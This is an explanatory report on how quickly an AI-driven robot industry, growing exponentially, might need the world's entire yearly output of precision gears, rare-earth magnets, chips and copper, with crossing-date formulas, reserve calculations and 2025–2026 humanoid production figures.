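# How many years until a fast-growing robot industry needs the world's whole output of chips, magnets, copper and precision parts?

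## What would it mean for robots to use up the world's supply of an input?

Factories today build robots much as they build cars. People design the parts, run the machine tools and do much of the assembly, and output grows as fast as firms can hire, invest and sell. Some researchers expect this to change if artificial intelligence (AI) becomes able to do physical work. Robots could then staff the factories that make robots, and also the mines, foundries and power stations that supply those factories. Production would grow exponentially, doubling at roughly equal intervals. Here, "robot sector" means the robots together with the factories, machines and power supply used to build more of them, and "doubling time" means the time it takes the sector's yearly production to double.

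A fast-growing robot industry would start out as a small customer in existing markets, buying gears, magnets, chips and copper from suppliers that mostly serve other users and whose output is fixed or grows slowly. If the industry's demand keeps doubling while supply does not, it will eventually need as much of some input in a year as the whole world produces. The year this happens is the crossing date for that input. From then on, the industry can no longer grow by outbidding other buyers and needs either more supply or robots that use less of the input.

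### Why robot production might grow exponentially

A country can build more factories, but the extra buildings and machines add little without people to staff them. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher, described AI as removing "the human bottleneck on the expansion of physical industry". Once robots supply the labour, industry can manufacture its own workforce along with its machines, and Shulman thinks the time industry takes to double could eventually fall to months. As evidence that physical things can copy themselves quickly, he points to cyanobacteria, which can double in as little as 12 hours, and duckweed, which can double in a couple of days. These examples show that fast self-copying is physically possible, but they are weaker evidence about machines, because duckweed finds its raw materials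 dissolved in the water it floats on, while a robot factory has to get neodymium and copper from outside mines.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, quantifies the same idea in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder notes that Americans today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because additional factories would have no one to staff them. If robots staffed the factories, far more output could go into new capacity, which would add to the next round of building. He finds that physical output could double roughly every year with 2017 production methods. Investors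 would have a strong reason to begin, because a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of one worker paid $30 an hour earns back its price in about six weeks.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 research note from the organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a set of factories whose machines make parts for other machines, so that the set as a whole can reproduce even if no single robot can build a copy of itself. They expect AI to direct human workers first, with fully automatic robot factories coming later, and they tentatively estimate that the number of robots will initially take a year or a few years to double.

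Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggests in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) that converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots a year within about five years. He bases the estimate on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If conversion loses half that capacity and a robot weighs about 80 kilograms, the factories could make a little under a billion robots a year. Weight is a rough guide, though, because cars and robots contain different things. For example, a car plant's tonnage doesn't measure the supply of the small precision gears that a robot needs in its joints. Todd acknowledges that some other input, such as a particular type of sensor, might turn out to be the bottleneck.

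All four arguments depend on AI that can run machines about as well as people do, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. An Effective Altruism Forum contributor who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) mostly leave the self-building loop out of their projections, reasoning that it would matter only after many capable robots were already at work. The first several doublings would therefore be ordinary manufacturing growth, with human engineers and factory workers and parts from ordinary suppliers.

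### What repeated doubling does to a fixed supply

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, and twenty multiply it by about a million. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the last column below applies this arithmetic to that number.

| Doublings | Multiple of the starting quantity | Robots built per year, starting from 16,000 |
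|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 512,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 16 million |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 520 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 17 billion |

An input can look inexhaustible for most of the robot industry's growth. Camera makers, for example, produce about 7 billion cameras a year, and Denain and Rivière calculate that a million humanoids a year would need less than 0.1% of them. Ten more doublings of robot production would raise that share to as much as 100%. In general, the industry uses about a thousandth of world output ten doublings before the crossing date, and half of it one doubling before. A thousandfold surplus therefore delays the crossing by ten doublings, which take ten years if the doubling time is one year and five years if it is six months.

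Most proponents of fast growth discuss material limits only briefly. Davidson and Hadshar state that the robot growth rate would stay constant as long as robot technology did, "ignoring resource constraints for simplicity". In a footnote, they argue that this simplification should do little harm because resource shortages have never capped economic growth, as people used materials more efficiently, switched to others or improved their mining. They also argue that a capable worker does not need scarce metals, since the human body consists largely of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, and that energy rather than materials should therefore set the final limit. They put that limit at around a hundred trillion humanoid robots, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run if each robot used as little power as a human body.

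The historical argument is weaker here than it looks, because the world economy has been doubling about every 15 years, which gave miners and engineers time to respond to each shortage. A sector that doubles every year would give them about one-fifteenth of that time. The argument from the human body is about the best robots that physics allows, but the robots that factories can build now use steel gears and neodymium magnets. A hundred trillion robots is also more than thirty doublings beyond present production, and many inputs could run short along the way. Davidson and Hadshar accept that such shortages are possible and call resource constraints an important area for further research.

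### Yearly output, reserves and embargoes

The crossing date is when the robot industry needs the world's whole yearly output of an input, such as all the copper that mines deliver or all the gearboxes that factories ship in a year. Meeting that need would leave nothing for other buyers, however much ore remains underground. "Running out" of a material can also mean exhausting the ore itself.

Reserves are a stock, the quantity in known deposits that miners could profitably extract today. *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder's longer technical series, puts copper mine output at roughly 23 million tonnes a year and reserves at 980 million tonnes, about 43 years' worth. Suppose the robot sector's copper use doubled every year until it took all 23 million tonnes. In a doubling series, each year's amount about equals the sum of all the earlier ones, so by the end of that final year the sector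 would have used some 46 million tonnes in total, less than 5% of reserves. With output fixed, the sector would not have sped up depletion, because mines would have dug the same copper anyway and the sector would have used what otherwise went to builders and cable makers.

Reserves would run out faster only if mining expanded along with the robot industry. If copper mining could also double every year after the crossing date, the 980 million tonnes of reserves would run out in the fifth year. Counting undiscovered deposits, which raises the estimate to 5 to 6 billion tonnes, would add less than three years. Rising costs would be more likely to limit mining than a lack of ore, since Shulman is right that miners have so far avoided predicted shortages by moving to poorer ores. Reserves of rare earths, the group of metals that includes neodymium, are even larger relative to annual output, at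 more than 90 million tonnes against about 390,000.

These figures are the basis for the claim that minerals would not stop an industrial explosion, and they support it for the first few doublings. But they measure the stock of minerals rather than yearly output. Binder's yearly doubling describes an economy that already has the right proportions, in which copper mines and gear plants grow in step with robots. Yearly output matters during the transition from today's economy, which he expects to be rougher, with investors outbidding other users for the robot supply chain and prices rising.

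An embargo is a political decision that can leave world output unchanged. The United States and some of its partners restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to a number of countries, as Shulman mentions in the interview with 80,000 Hours. Dysprosium, a rare earth that some magnets need, comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. A government could cut off a robot maker that needs only a few tonnes of it, even in a year when the world has plenty. Growth rates can't be used to predict when a government will do this, and the crossing dates for gears, magnets, chips and copper don't account for embargoes or the exhaustion of reserves.

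### What the four inputs do in a robot

Robots use precision gears and screws to move their limbs. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque. A reducer, a compact gearbox between motor and joint, trades speed for torque so that a small motor can lift a heavy arm. Denain and Rivière put 20 to 40 reducers in a typical humanoid, depending on the design. Planetary gearboxes carry the load in joints such as the thighs, cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and flat strain wave gears fit the tight spaces of wrists and fingers. Where a limb needs a straight push, the motor turns a screw, which moves a nut along its threaded shaft. Manufacturers have to machine reducers to within micrometres, and the current market for them is far smaller than the one that mass-produced humanoids would create.

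Robot motors contain rare-earth magnets. Current in a motor's coils creates a magnetic field that pushes against the magnets' field and turns the shaft. Stronger magnets give more torque for the same weight, which matters a lot in an arm because the shoulder motor must also lift the elbow and wrist motors. The strongest magnets in common use are an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. Those that must work at high temperature also contain dysprosium, about 2 to 4% of their mass. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths, but *The AI industrial explosion* puts their energy product, the usual measure of magnetic strength for a given volume, at roughly a tenth that of neodymium magnets.

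Robots need simple chips to read their sensors and regulate the current in each motor, and, above all, advanced processors to run the AI model. The advanced processors are scarcer, and they don't have to be inside the robot. Binder's model puts them all in data centers, where one server can serve many robots. Counting only the chips inside a humanoid could therefore miss most of the chips it depends on.

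Copper carries current in the robot's motor coils and in the wiring between battery, processor and joints. Much more of it lies outside the robot, in the generators, transformers and cables of the factories and power stations that the sector would have to build. Aluminium can replace copper in many places, but a motor with aluminium coils is about 1.3 times as large and heavy for the same output. The extra size and weight matter less in a factory pump than in a robot's forearm.

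### The reference case

We compare the four inputs under the same assumptions about robots. In the reference case, manufacturers build 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and production doubles every year after that. World output of each input stays at its latest yearly figure, and the robot sector can buy all of it. The yearly doubling is close to what Binder and, more tentatively, Davidson and Hadshar expect of an automated economy. Denain and Rivière find that humanoid production has recently doubled every six months, but they regard that pace as anomalous because production started from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

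The reference case is a baseline for comparison, not a forecast. Gear makers and mines will probably expand, which would make the real crossing dates later than the calculated ones. Carmakers, phone makers and power companies will keep buying magnets, chips and copper, which would make the dates earlier. So would demand from four-legged robots, robotic arms and drones, which the 16,000 figure leaves out.

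## How is the date calculated?

Dividing the world's yearly output of an input by the amount robot makers use now gives the factor by which their use must grow to take all of it. The number of doublings in that factor, multiplied by the time each doubling takes, gives the number of years until that happens. The same arithmetic works for gears, magnets, chips and copper.

### Fixed world output

Suppose each robot takes one kilogram of some material. This quantity per robot is the material's input intensity. The 16,000 humanoids that manufacturers built in 2025 would then have used 16 tonnes. If the world produces 16,000 tonnes a year, it produces 1,000 times as much as robot makers use, and this factor is the supply ratio, R. World output would be enough for 16 million robots a year, which is the robot ceiling. Robot makers would need all of that output when their production reaches the ceiling,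 which is R times its present level.

Write T for the doubling time in years. After t years production has doubled t ÷ T times, so the sector's yearly use is its starting use multiplied by 2^(t ÷ T). Use equals world output when

2^(t ÷ T) = R

The base-2 logarithm of a number, log₂, is the number of doublings that lead from 1 to that number. Taking it on both sides gives t ÷ T = log₂(R), and so

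crossing date = T × log₂(R)

For a supply ratio of 1,000, the logarithm gives 9.97 doublings, so the crossing date is 10.0 years away with yearly doubling (2035 in the reference case) and 5.0 years away with doubling every six months. Market size doesn't matter by itself, so a metal that mines produce by the million tonnes and a part that a few factories make by the thousand have the same crossing date if their supply ratios are the same.

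### How far a changed assumption moves the date

Input intensity, starting production and world output affect the date only through R. If each robot uses k times as much of the input, R falls to R ÷ k. Because log₂(R ÷ k) = log₂(R) − log₂(k), the crossing date comes T × log₂(k) years sooner. Doubling the intensity, doubling starting production or halving world output brings the date forward by one doubling time, from 10.0 years to 9.0 in the example. A tenfold error in any of these figures moves the date by 3.3 doubling times.

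The physicist Albert Bartlett, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), illustrated this with bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. At 11:59 they find three more empty bottles, quadrupling their space, but by 12:02 all four are full. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study of population and industrial growth by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team for the Club of Rome, found much the same for farmland. World population was then doubling about every 33 years, and each doubling of the yield per hectare delayed the land shortage by only about 30 years. The delay was slightly shorter than the doubling time, at least partly because the extra people also needed land for houses and roads.

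Changing the doubling time, T, has a much larger effect than changing the intensity, because T multiplies the whole logarithm. If world output is fixed, halving T halves the wait, whatever the supply ratio, R. With the doubling time held at one year, designers would have to put 32 times as much of the input into every robot to bring a ten-year date down to five years. In general, halving the doubling time has the same effect as multiplying the intensity by the square root of R. The more plentiful an input is, the more its date depends on the pace of growth and the less on how much each robot contains.

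The contents of future robots are uncertain, but an estimate of input intensity that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by only one doubling, which is a year in the reference case and three years if production doubles every three years. An error of the same size in the doubling time would double or halve the calculated wait, and the doubling time is also harder to know in advance. It may also change as the sector grows. If each doubling were quicker than the last, the sector would still need about ten doublings to grow by a factor of 1,000, but they would take less time.

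### Growing supply

Miners and factory owners usually describe growth as a yearly percentage, so the doubling time, T, can also be given as a rate. The continuous growth rate of production, g, is ln 2 ÷ T, where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. Production that doubles every year therefore has a continuous growth rate of 69.3% a year. It rises by 100% over the year because the increase itself grows. Binder reports his results as continuous rates. In *The AI industrial explosion*, for example, he estimates 0.59 a year, a doubling time of 1.2 years, for an automated economy that runs its plants around the clock, after allowing for the cost of robots, more expensive mining and construction delays.

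A common shortcut, the "rule of 70", estimates the doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the yearly percentage growth. It works well for slow growth, giving ten years at 7%. At 100% a year it gives 0.7 years, but the true answer is one year.

Now let world output grow at a continuous rate s. After t years it has multiplied by e^(st), while the sector's use has multiplied by e^(gt). The two are equal when e^(gt) = R × e^(st), or e^((g − s)t) = R. Taking natural logarithms gives

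crossing date = ln R ÷ (ln 2 ÷ T − s)

If s is zero, this is the earlier formula in different notation. For a supply ratio of 1,000, it gives these crossing dates, in years from the start:

| Doubling time of robot production | World output fixed | Output grows 5% a year | Output grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 1 year | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| 3 years | 30 | 38 | 53 |
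| 10 years | 100 | 358 | never |
| 15 years | 149 | never | never |

Ordinary supply growth hardly delays the date if the robot sector doubles every year. In 10.7 years, 5% annual growth raises world output by a factor of 1.7, which is about three-quarters of a doubling, so the sector needs the whole output three-quarters of a year later. If the sector takes three years to double, suppliers have 38 years to expand. They raise output almost sevenfold, or 2.75 doublings, and each doubling delays the date by three years.

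If the robot sector grows no faster than its suppliers, its demand never reaches their whole output. With supply growing 5% a year, this is the case when the sector's doubling time is at least ln 2 ÷ 0.05, or about 14 years. With 10% supply growth, the threshold is about 7 years. These thresholds apply only if supply grows by a constant percentage each year. If suppliers add a constant tonnage instead, exponential demand eventually overtakes supply, however slowly it doubles.

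Steady improvement in robot design delays the crossing date in the same way as supply growth. If engineers reduce the input in each new robot at a continuous rate of 10% a year, the sector's use grows at g − 0.10 instead of g. Together with 5% supply growth, this moves the crossing date from 10.0 years to 12.7 if the industry doubles every year, and from 30 years to 85 if it doubles every three years. Engineers may well manage that rate for a few years, but after 85 years each new robot would contain only about a five-thousandth of the original amount of material.

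### Sharing the input with other buyers

Robot makers can't realistically buy everything the world produces. The available share is the part of world output that they can get in competition with other users. If it is one-half, the sector runs short when its use reaches half of world output, one doubling before the crossing date. In general the available share multiplies the supply ratio:

date of shortage = T × log₂(available share × R)

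If only 10% of world output is available to the robot industry, the shortage comes 3.3 doublings earlier than if all of it were. In the example, that is after 6.6 years instead of 10.0 if production doubles every year, and after 3.3 years instead of 5.0 if it doubles every six months. In Bartlett's bottle, where the bacteria double every minute and fill the bottle at noon, they take up a tenth of the space about three minutes and twenty seconds before noon.

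Other buyers might keep buying as much as they do now, leaving robot makers with only the increase in supply. Suppose output grows 5% a year and R is again 1,000. A sector that doubles yearly would absorb the entire increase after 9.2 years, compared with 10.7 years if it could buy everything. The difference is small because nine years of 5% growth raises annual output by more than half.

The available share can also shrink as the growing sector expands. In the farmland calculation, the MIT team allowed 0.4 hectares to feed each person and another 0.08 hectares per person for houses, roads and waste sites. Leaving out the 0.08 hectares delayed the shortage by about ten years. The team also expected food prices to rise and some people to eat less or go hungry well before the two curves met. Buyers of a robot input would likewise notice the shortage before the calculated date, because prices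 start to rise while some of the input is still left for everyone else.

### From robots in use to robots built

The reference case starts from yearly production, but many forecasts give the number of robots in use. To convert one into the other, note that makers have to build robots both to enlarge the stock and to replace the ones that wear out. If the stock doubles every T years, it grows at the rate ln 2 ÷ T, and so

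yearly production = robots in use × (ln 2 ÷ T + scrapping rate)

where the scrapping rate is the share of robots in use that owners discard each year. Binder uses the same accounting for all industrial equipment in *The AI industrial explosion*, with equipment losing 10 to 20% of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4%.

If 10% of robots are scrapped each year and the stock doubles every year, makers produce robots at a yearly rate of 79 for every 100 in use. Starting with 100 robots, they build about 114 over the next twelve months, 100 to double the stock and 14 to replace scrapped robots. The yearly rate is 149 per 100 in use if the stock doubles every six months, and 33 if it doubles every three years. A faster-growing sector therefore needs more of every input for each robot already in use.

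If a calculation starts from the number of robots in use, faster growth also raises the starting demand for inputs. Suppose world output of an input would be enough to build 1,000 times as many robots each year as are now in use, and 10% of robots are scrapped each year. Robot production would need all of that output in 10.3 years if the number of robots doubles every year, and in 4.7 years if it doubles every six months. Halving the doubling time cuts the wait by more than half. Calculations that start from known production, such as the 16,000 robots made in 2025, don't need to adjust the starting demand from the robots themselves for the growth rate.

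A constant scrapping rate probably overstates replacement in a young industry. If every robot lasted exactly ten years and production doubled yearly, the robots scrapped each year would be those built ten years earlier, when production was about a thousandth as large. Recycling them would supply about a thousandth of the material needed for new robots. This is one reason recycling does little for an industry growing this fast, though it can supply much of the metal for a slow-growing one.

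The factories behind the robots also need inputs. Direct intensity counts only what is inside the robot, while total intensity adds the robot's share of what goes into the factories, machines and power supply. Because a growing sector must expand its factories as well, total intensity depends on the doubling time. Suppose a robot contains 5 kilograms of some metal, and the plant needed to build one robot a year contains another 10 kilograms and wears out at 15% a year. For each robot that leaves the factory, the sector must put 10 × (ln 2 ÷ T + 0.15) kilograms into plant:

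| Doubling time | Metal in the robot (kg) | Metal in new and replacement plant (kg) | Total intensity (kg per robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| 1 year | 5 | 8.4 | 13.4 |
| 3 years | 5 | 3.8 | 8.8 |

Going from yearly to six-monthly doubling raises total intensity by about half. If the supply ratio for total use was 1,000 at the slower pace, it is about 660 at the faster one. The crossing then comes after 4.7 years, instead of the 5.0 years that a ratio of 1,000 would give at the faster pace. The correction is modest because the date depends on the logarithm of the ratio.

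Factories also buy materials before they finish the robots. If the sector buys an input one year before completing the robots that need it, its purchases run one year ahead of production, and the crossing date comes one year sooner, whatever the supply ratio or doubling time. Binder points out that the average delay for materials used to build a factory is only about half the construction time, because builders install the last materials just before opening. If a factory takes six months to build, its materials wait about three months on average, so the crossing date for those materials would come about three months sooner.

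### Several inputs at once

A robot needs all of its inputs, so the earliest crossing date is the one that matters. In Binder's model, production uses inputs in fixed proportions, so a surplus of copper can't make up for missing gears. The first shortage can therefore be found by calculating each input's date separately and taking the earliest. Each later date assumes that the earlier shortages have been resolved. If gears run short in year six, the sector stops doubling on schedule, and a copper date of year twelve holds only if gear makers have caught up by then.

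If world output is fixed, the input with the smallest supply ratio always runs short first, because each date is the doubling time T multiplied by the logarithm of that input's supply ratio. The doubling time changes when the shortage comes but not which input causes it. If supply grows, the doubling time can also change which input runs short first. For example, a mined material might have a supply ratio of 1,000 and fixed output, while a manufactured part has a supply ratio of 200 and makers who expand by 20% a year. If robot production doubles yearly, the material runs short after 10.0 years and the part after 10.7. If it doubles every six months, the part runs short after 4.5 years and the material after 5.0, because the part's makers have too little time to make up for their smaller starting surplus.

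### The older calculation: when reserves run out

The best-known calculation of this type gives a different date, the year in which growing use empties the known deposits. If yearly use starts at u and grows at the continuous rate g, total use over the next t years is the area under the curve, which is (u ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1). Setting this equal to reserves and solving for t gives

exhaustion date = ln(1 + g × reserves ÷ u) ÷ g

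The MIT team published the results in *The Limits to Growth* as the "exponential index", next to the "static index", which is reserves divided by present use. The world had 775 million tonnes of known chromium reserves and mined 1.85 million tonnes a year, enough for 420 years at a constant rate. If use grew 2.6% a year, the reserves would last 95 years, and five times the reserves would last only 154. For copper, the static index was 36 years and the exponential index 21, so the known deposits would have run out in the early 1990s. But miners have since found so much more copper that reserves today are about three times the 308 million tonnes in the 1972 table.

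Bartlett popularised the formula, which he called the "exponential expiration time", through a lecture he had given over 1,540 times by 2005, according to the University of Colorado at Boulder's *CU's Al Bartlett To Give Renowned Talk On Exponential Growth Feb. 26* (2005). The appendix to his 1978 article contains the derivation above, which uses only first-year calculus. He especially liked to use the formula against the claim that American coal would last 500 years. In a later version of the lecture, *English transcript of Arithmetic, Population and Energy*, he calculated that coal would last roughly 240 to 500 years with no growth in mining, depending on how much of it miners could recover, but only 72 to 94 years if mining kept growing at 2.86% a year, its average over the previous two decades.

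The exponential index and the crossing date both divide a logarithm by a growth rate, but they apply to different situations. In 1972 the MIT team considered growing demand from the whole world economy. They assumed that mines would expand in step with demand, so yearly output could not fall short and only the ore in the ground could run out. The robot sector's suppliers expand slowly or not at all, so yearly output can run short first.

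If an input has a supply ratio of 1,000 and reserves worth 40 years of world output, those reserves would last the robot sector alone 40,000 years at its present rate of use. If the sector's use doubles every year, the exhaustion formula gives 14.8 years. But the sector already needs all of world output after 10.0 years, and to exhaust the reserves in year 14.8 it would have to be using 28 times what the world now mines. If mining stays fixed, the reserves last 40 years. The crossing date is ten doublings away, so it comes before the reserves run out if the doubling time is under about four years. If the sector grows more slowly, the older worry about reserves is more pressing.

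The MIT team also worked through a case very close to a crossing date. If industry recycled all its chromium from 1970 onward, the stock would never shrink, and the limit would come when one year's demand exceeded the entire stock. The team calculated that this would take 235 years. Here the static index of 420 serves as the supply ratio. At 2.6% growth, use doubles every 26.7 years, and 26.7 × log₂(420) is 232 years, close to the team's figure.

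Both formulas assume that growth continues at full speed until the limit and then stops, so neither is a forecast. Bartlett told his audiences that it made no sense to expect this. He defended the calculation because business and political leaders were aiming for steady growth and ought to know where it would lead, and he thought a curve that rises, peaks and declines better described how people use up a resource. The MIT team also had a more detailed model, in which prices rise as ore gets poorer and buyers switch to other metals. In that model, a resource like chromium lasted 125 years, compared with 95 under the exponential index and 420 under the static index.

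## How many robots are built now, and how fast could the number double?

Counts of the humanoid robots manufacturers build today differ by a factor of two or more. Estimates of the doubling time range from a few months to eight years, depending on the kind of robot and whether people or robots build it.

### Robots built in 2025

Denain and Rivière estimated production in 2025 for five kinds of robot and measured how fast each had grown since 2022.

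| Kind of robot | Built in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly robot vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time across all five is about three years. Robotic arms are the oldest and slowest-growing kind, and most go to electronics and car factories. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and forecast 806,000 for 2029 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). Sales growing 11% a year double in a little under seven years, while the forecast implies about ten. Sales of robots that carry goods, clean floors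 or guide visitors are growing faster. The federation reported that they rose 24% to almost 250,000 (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026), and at that rate they double in a little over three years.

Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one. Quadruped makers went from a few thousand a year to 81,000 by selling them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese firms also cut prices to as little as $1,600, over 90% below those of the American maker Boston Dynamics. Humanoids have no comparable market yet, and going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. If the humanoid trend continued, makers would build 75 million humanoids in 2031 and only 24 million quadrupeds, although quadrupeds outsold humanoids five to one in 2025. Still, humanoid production has grown this fast with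 little investment in automated production lines or specialised suppliers. If humanoids became useful, that investment might follow and sustain the growth.

### What the 2026 counts add

Organisations that count humanoids define them differently. The International Federation of Robotics put 2025 sales at about 7,000, less than half of Denain and Rivière's estimate. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, the federation left out consumer and military robots and counted only machines taller than 140 centimetres. The height limit excludes the G1, a model about 1.3 metres tall from the Chinese firm Unitree. The G1 has sold more units than any other humanoid, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

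Three market-research firms counted worldwide robot shipments in the first half of 2026: Smart Analytics Global (reported in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), Counterpoint Research (The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026) and IDC (Gasgoo's *IDC*, 2026). The last column converts each firm's yearly growth figure for shipments into a doubling time.

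| Firm | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Multiple of first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | 3.7 | 6.3 months |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | almost 4 | about 6 months |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 5.3 | 5.0 months |

A Chinese industry committee gives a much higher number, claiming that China alone shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in those six months (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). Part of the disagreement may come from whether to count robots with a human-like torso on wheels. Unitree argues that they aren't humanoids, while its rival AgiBot, the largest maker by shipments, sells a series of them. The gap between 19,100 and 40,000 is about one doubling, so it would shift a crossing date by a year in the reference case. The research firms agree much more closely on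 growth, and their figures show the six-month trend continuing through the middle of 2026.

Growth may have slowed since then. According to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and over 38,000 so far that year. Shipments had averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half, so they were doubling roughly every eight months. A single quarter is weak evidence, but it shows that the reference case starts too low. The reference case doubles yearly from 16,000 robots a year, which gives 32,000 for the whole of 2026, and makers had passed that by the end of September. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. That is three-quarters of a doubling above the reference case, so every crossing date in it would come about nine months sooner.

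Humanoid shipments have changed more than the mix of buyers. According to Counterpoint figures reported by El Diario Web, 33.6% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, 27% to research and the production of training data, 19% to guiding visitors, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were testing humanoids in their plants one or two at a time, or sometimes by the dozen. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, though Counterpoint expects factories and logistics firms to buy noticeably more in the first half of 2027. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments, but that probably includes robots that greet shoppers. Denain and Rivière's main reason for distrusting the trend therefore still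 holds, because few of these robots pay for themselves by doing physical work.

Manufacturers' reports are also mixed. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot had built a total of 20,000 humanoids by September, and its revenue for the first half of 2026 was almost twice that of all 2025. Unitree's revenue rose by only 56% over the first nine months, which implies a doubling time of about 19 months, though that revenue includes sales of quadrupeds.

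Forecasters expect growth to slow. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 by 2030, a doubling time of about 16 months. Bank of America forecasts 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, a doubling time of about 13 months. The reference case has 512,000 in 2030, close to the lower forecast. Some makers aim much higher. The German firm NEURA Robotics wants to build several million robots a year by 2030, according to Adamas Intelligence's *First US humanoid pure-play IPO readies*. NEURA's order book of just over $1 billion would pay for about 10,000 robots at $100,000 each.

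### Growth after a sudden rise in demand

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, buyers would want far more of them than makers could supply. To judge how fast production might grow, Denain and Rivière looked at goods that governments urgently needed in wartime. They compared the factor by which yearly production grew before and after each shock, and the last column shows the ratio of the two.

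| Case | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
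| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. Quadruped production doubles every ten months, so it grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying that by their range gives a yearly factor of 3.2 to 5.1, or a doubling time of five to seven months. They give five to eight months. For drones, wheeled robots and arms, they estimate 10 to 16 months.

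A handful of wars is too little evidence to predict how fast a robot boom would go. A machine that could replace most manual workers would be worth more to its buyers than any item in the table, so manufacturers could spend far more on removing obstacles. But a peacetime market has no equivalent of a wartime government's power to order car companies to make tanks. There is also a limit to how much urgency can speed up production. Even with government money, the United States needed four years to build its synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

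Making more robots also requires more factories. Tesla began trial production in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground, and Denain and Rivière consider six to nine months realistic for China if money is not a constraint. Most Chinese factories take 10 to 12 months to build, and those in Western countries usually take two years or more. Refitting an existing car plant in the West takes 6 to 10 months. The number of factories needed looks manageable. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, given the floor space per robot that Denain and Rivière expect. About 40,000 people could build these plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

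They then suppose that demand rises at the end of 2027, when makers are already building 200,000 humanoids a year. This is reasonable, since Counterpoint's count for the third quarter of 2026 amounts to 64,000 a year, which would reach 200,000 by then if it doubled every ten months. Applying the wartime factors for three years gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They lower this estimate to allow for construction time and the supply of precision reducers. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Starting from 200,000, the achievable range means doubling every 9 to 12 months, and the plausible range means doubling every 6 to 8 months.

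### Could car plants do it faster?

Todd's estimate of almost a billion robots a year from converted car plants is about a hundred times the top of that plausible range. To go from 16,000 to a billion in five years, makers would have to multiply production by nine every year. American rubber makers, the fastest case in the wartime table, multiplied theirs by 4.65 a year. Converting car plants might be faster than these precedents because the buildings, workers and suppliers already exist, and many plants could convert at the same time. Ford refitted its Louisville plant for electric cars in 8 to 10 months.

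Todd converted cars into robots by weight, but converting by floor space gives a much smaller number. Denain and Rivière estimate that car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year, so making the world's 90 million cars a year takes roughly 900 million square feet. They expect a humanoid factory to make about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, which would give some 80 million robots a year if every car plant switched over. That figure is uncertain because it assumes that Agility Robotics, an American firm, will reach 60% of its target for a factory that now makes only a few hundred robots a year. Robots are also much smaller than cars, so a mature factory might make more of them per square foot.

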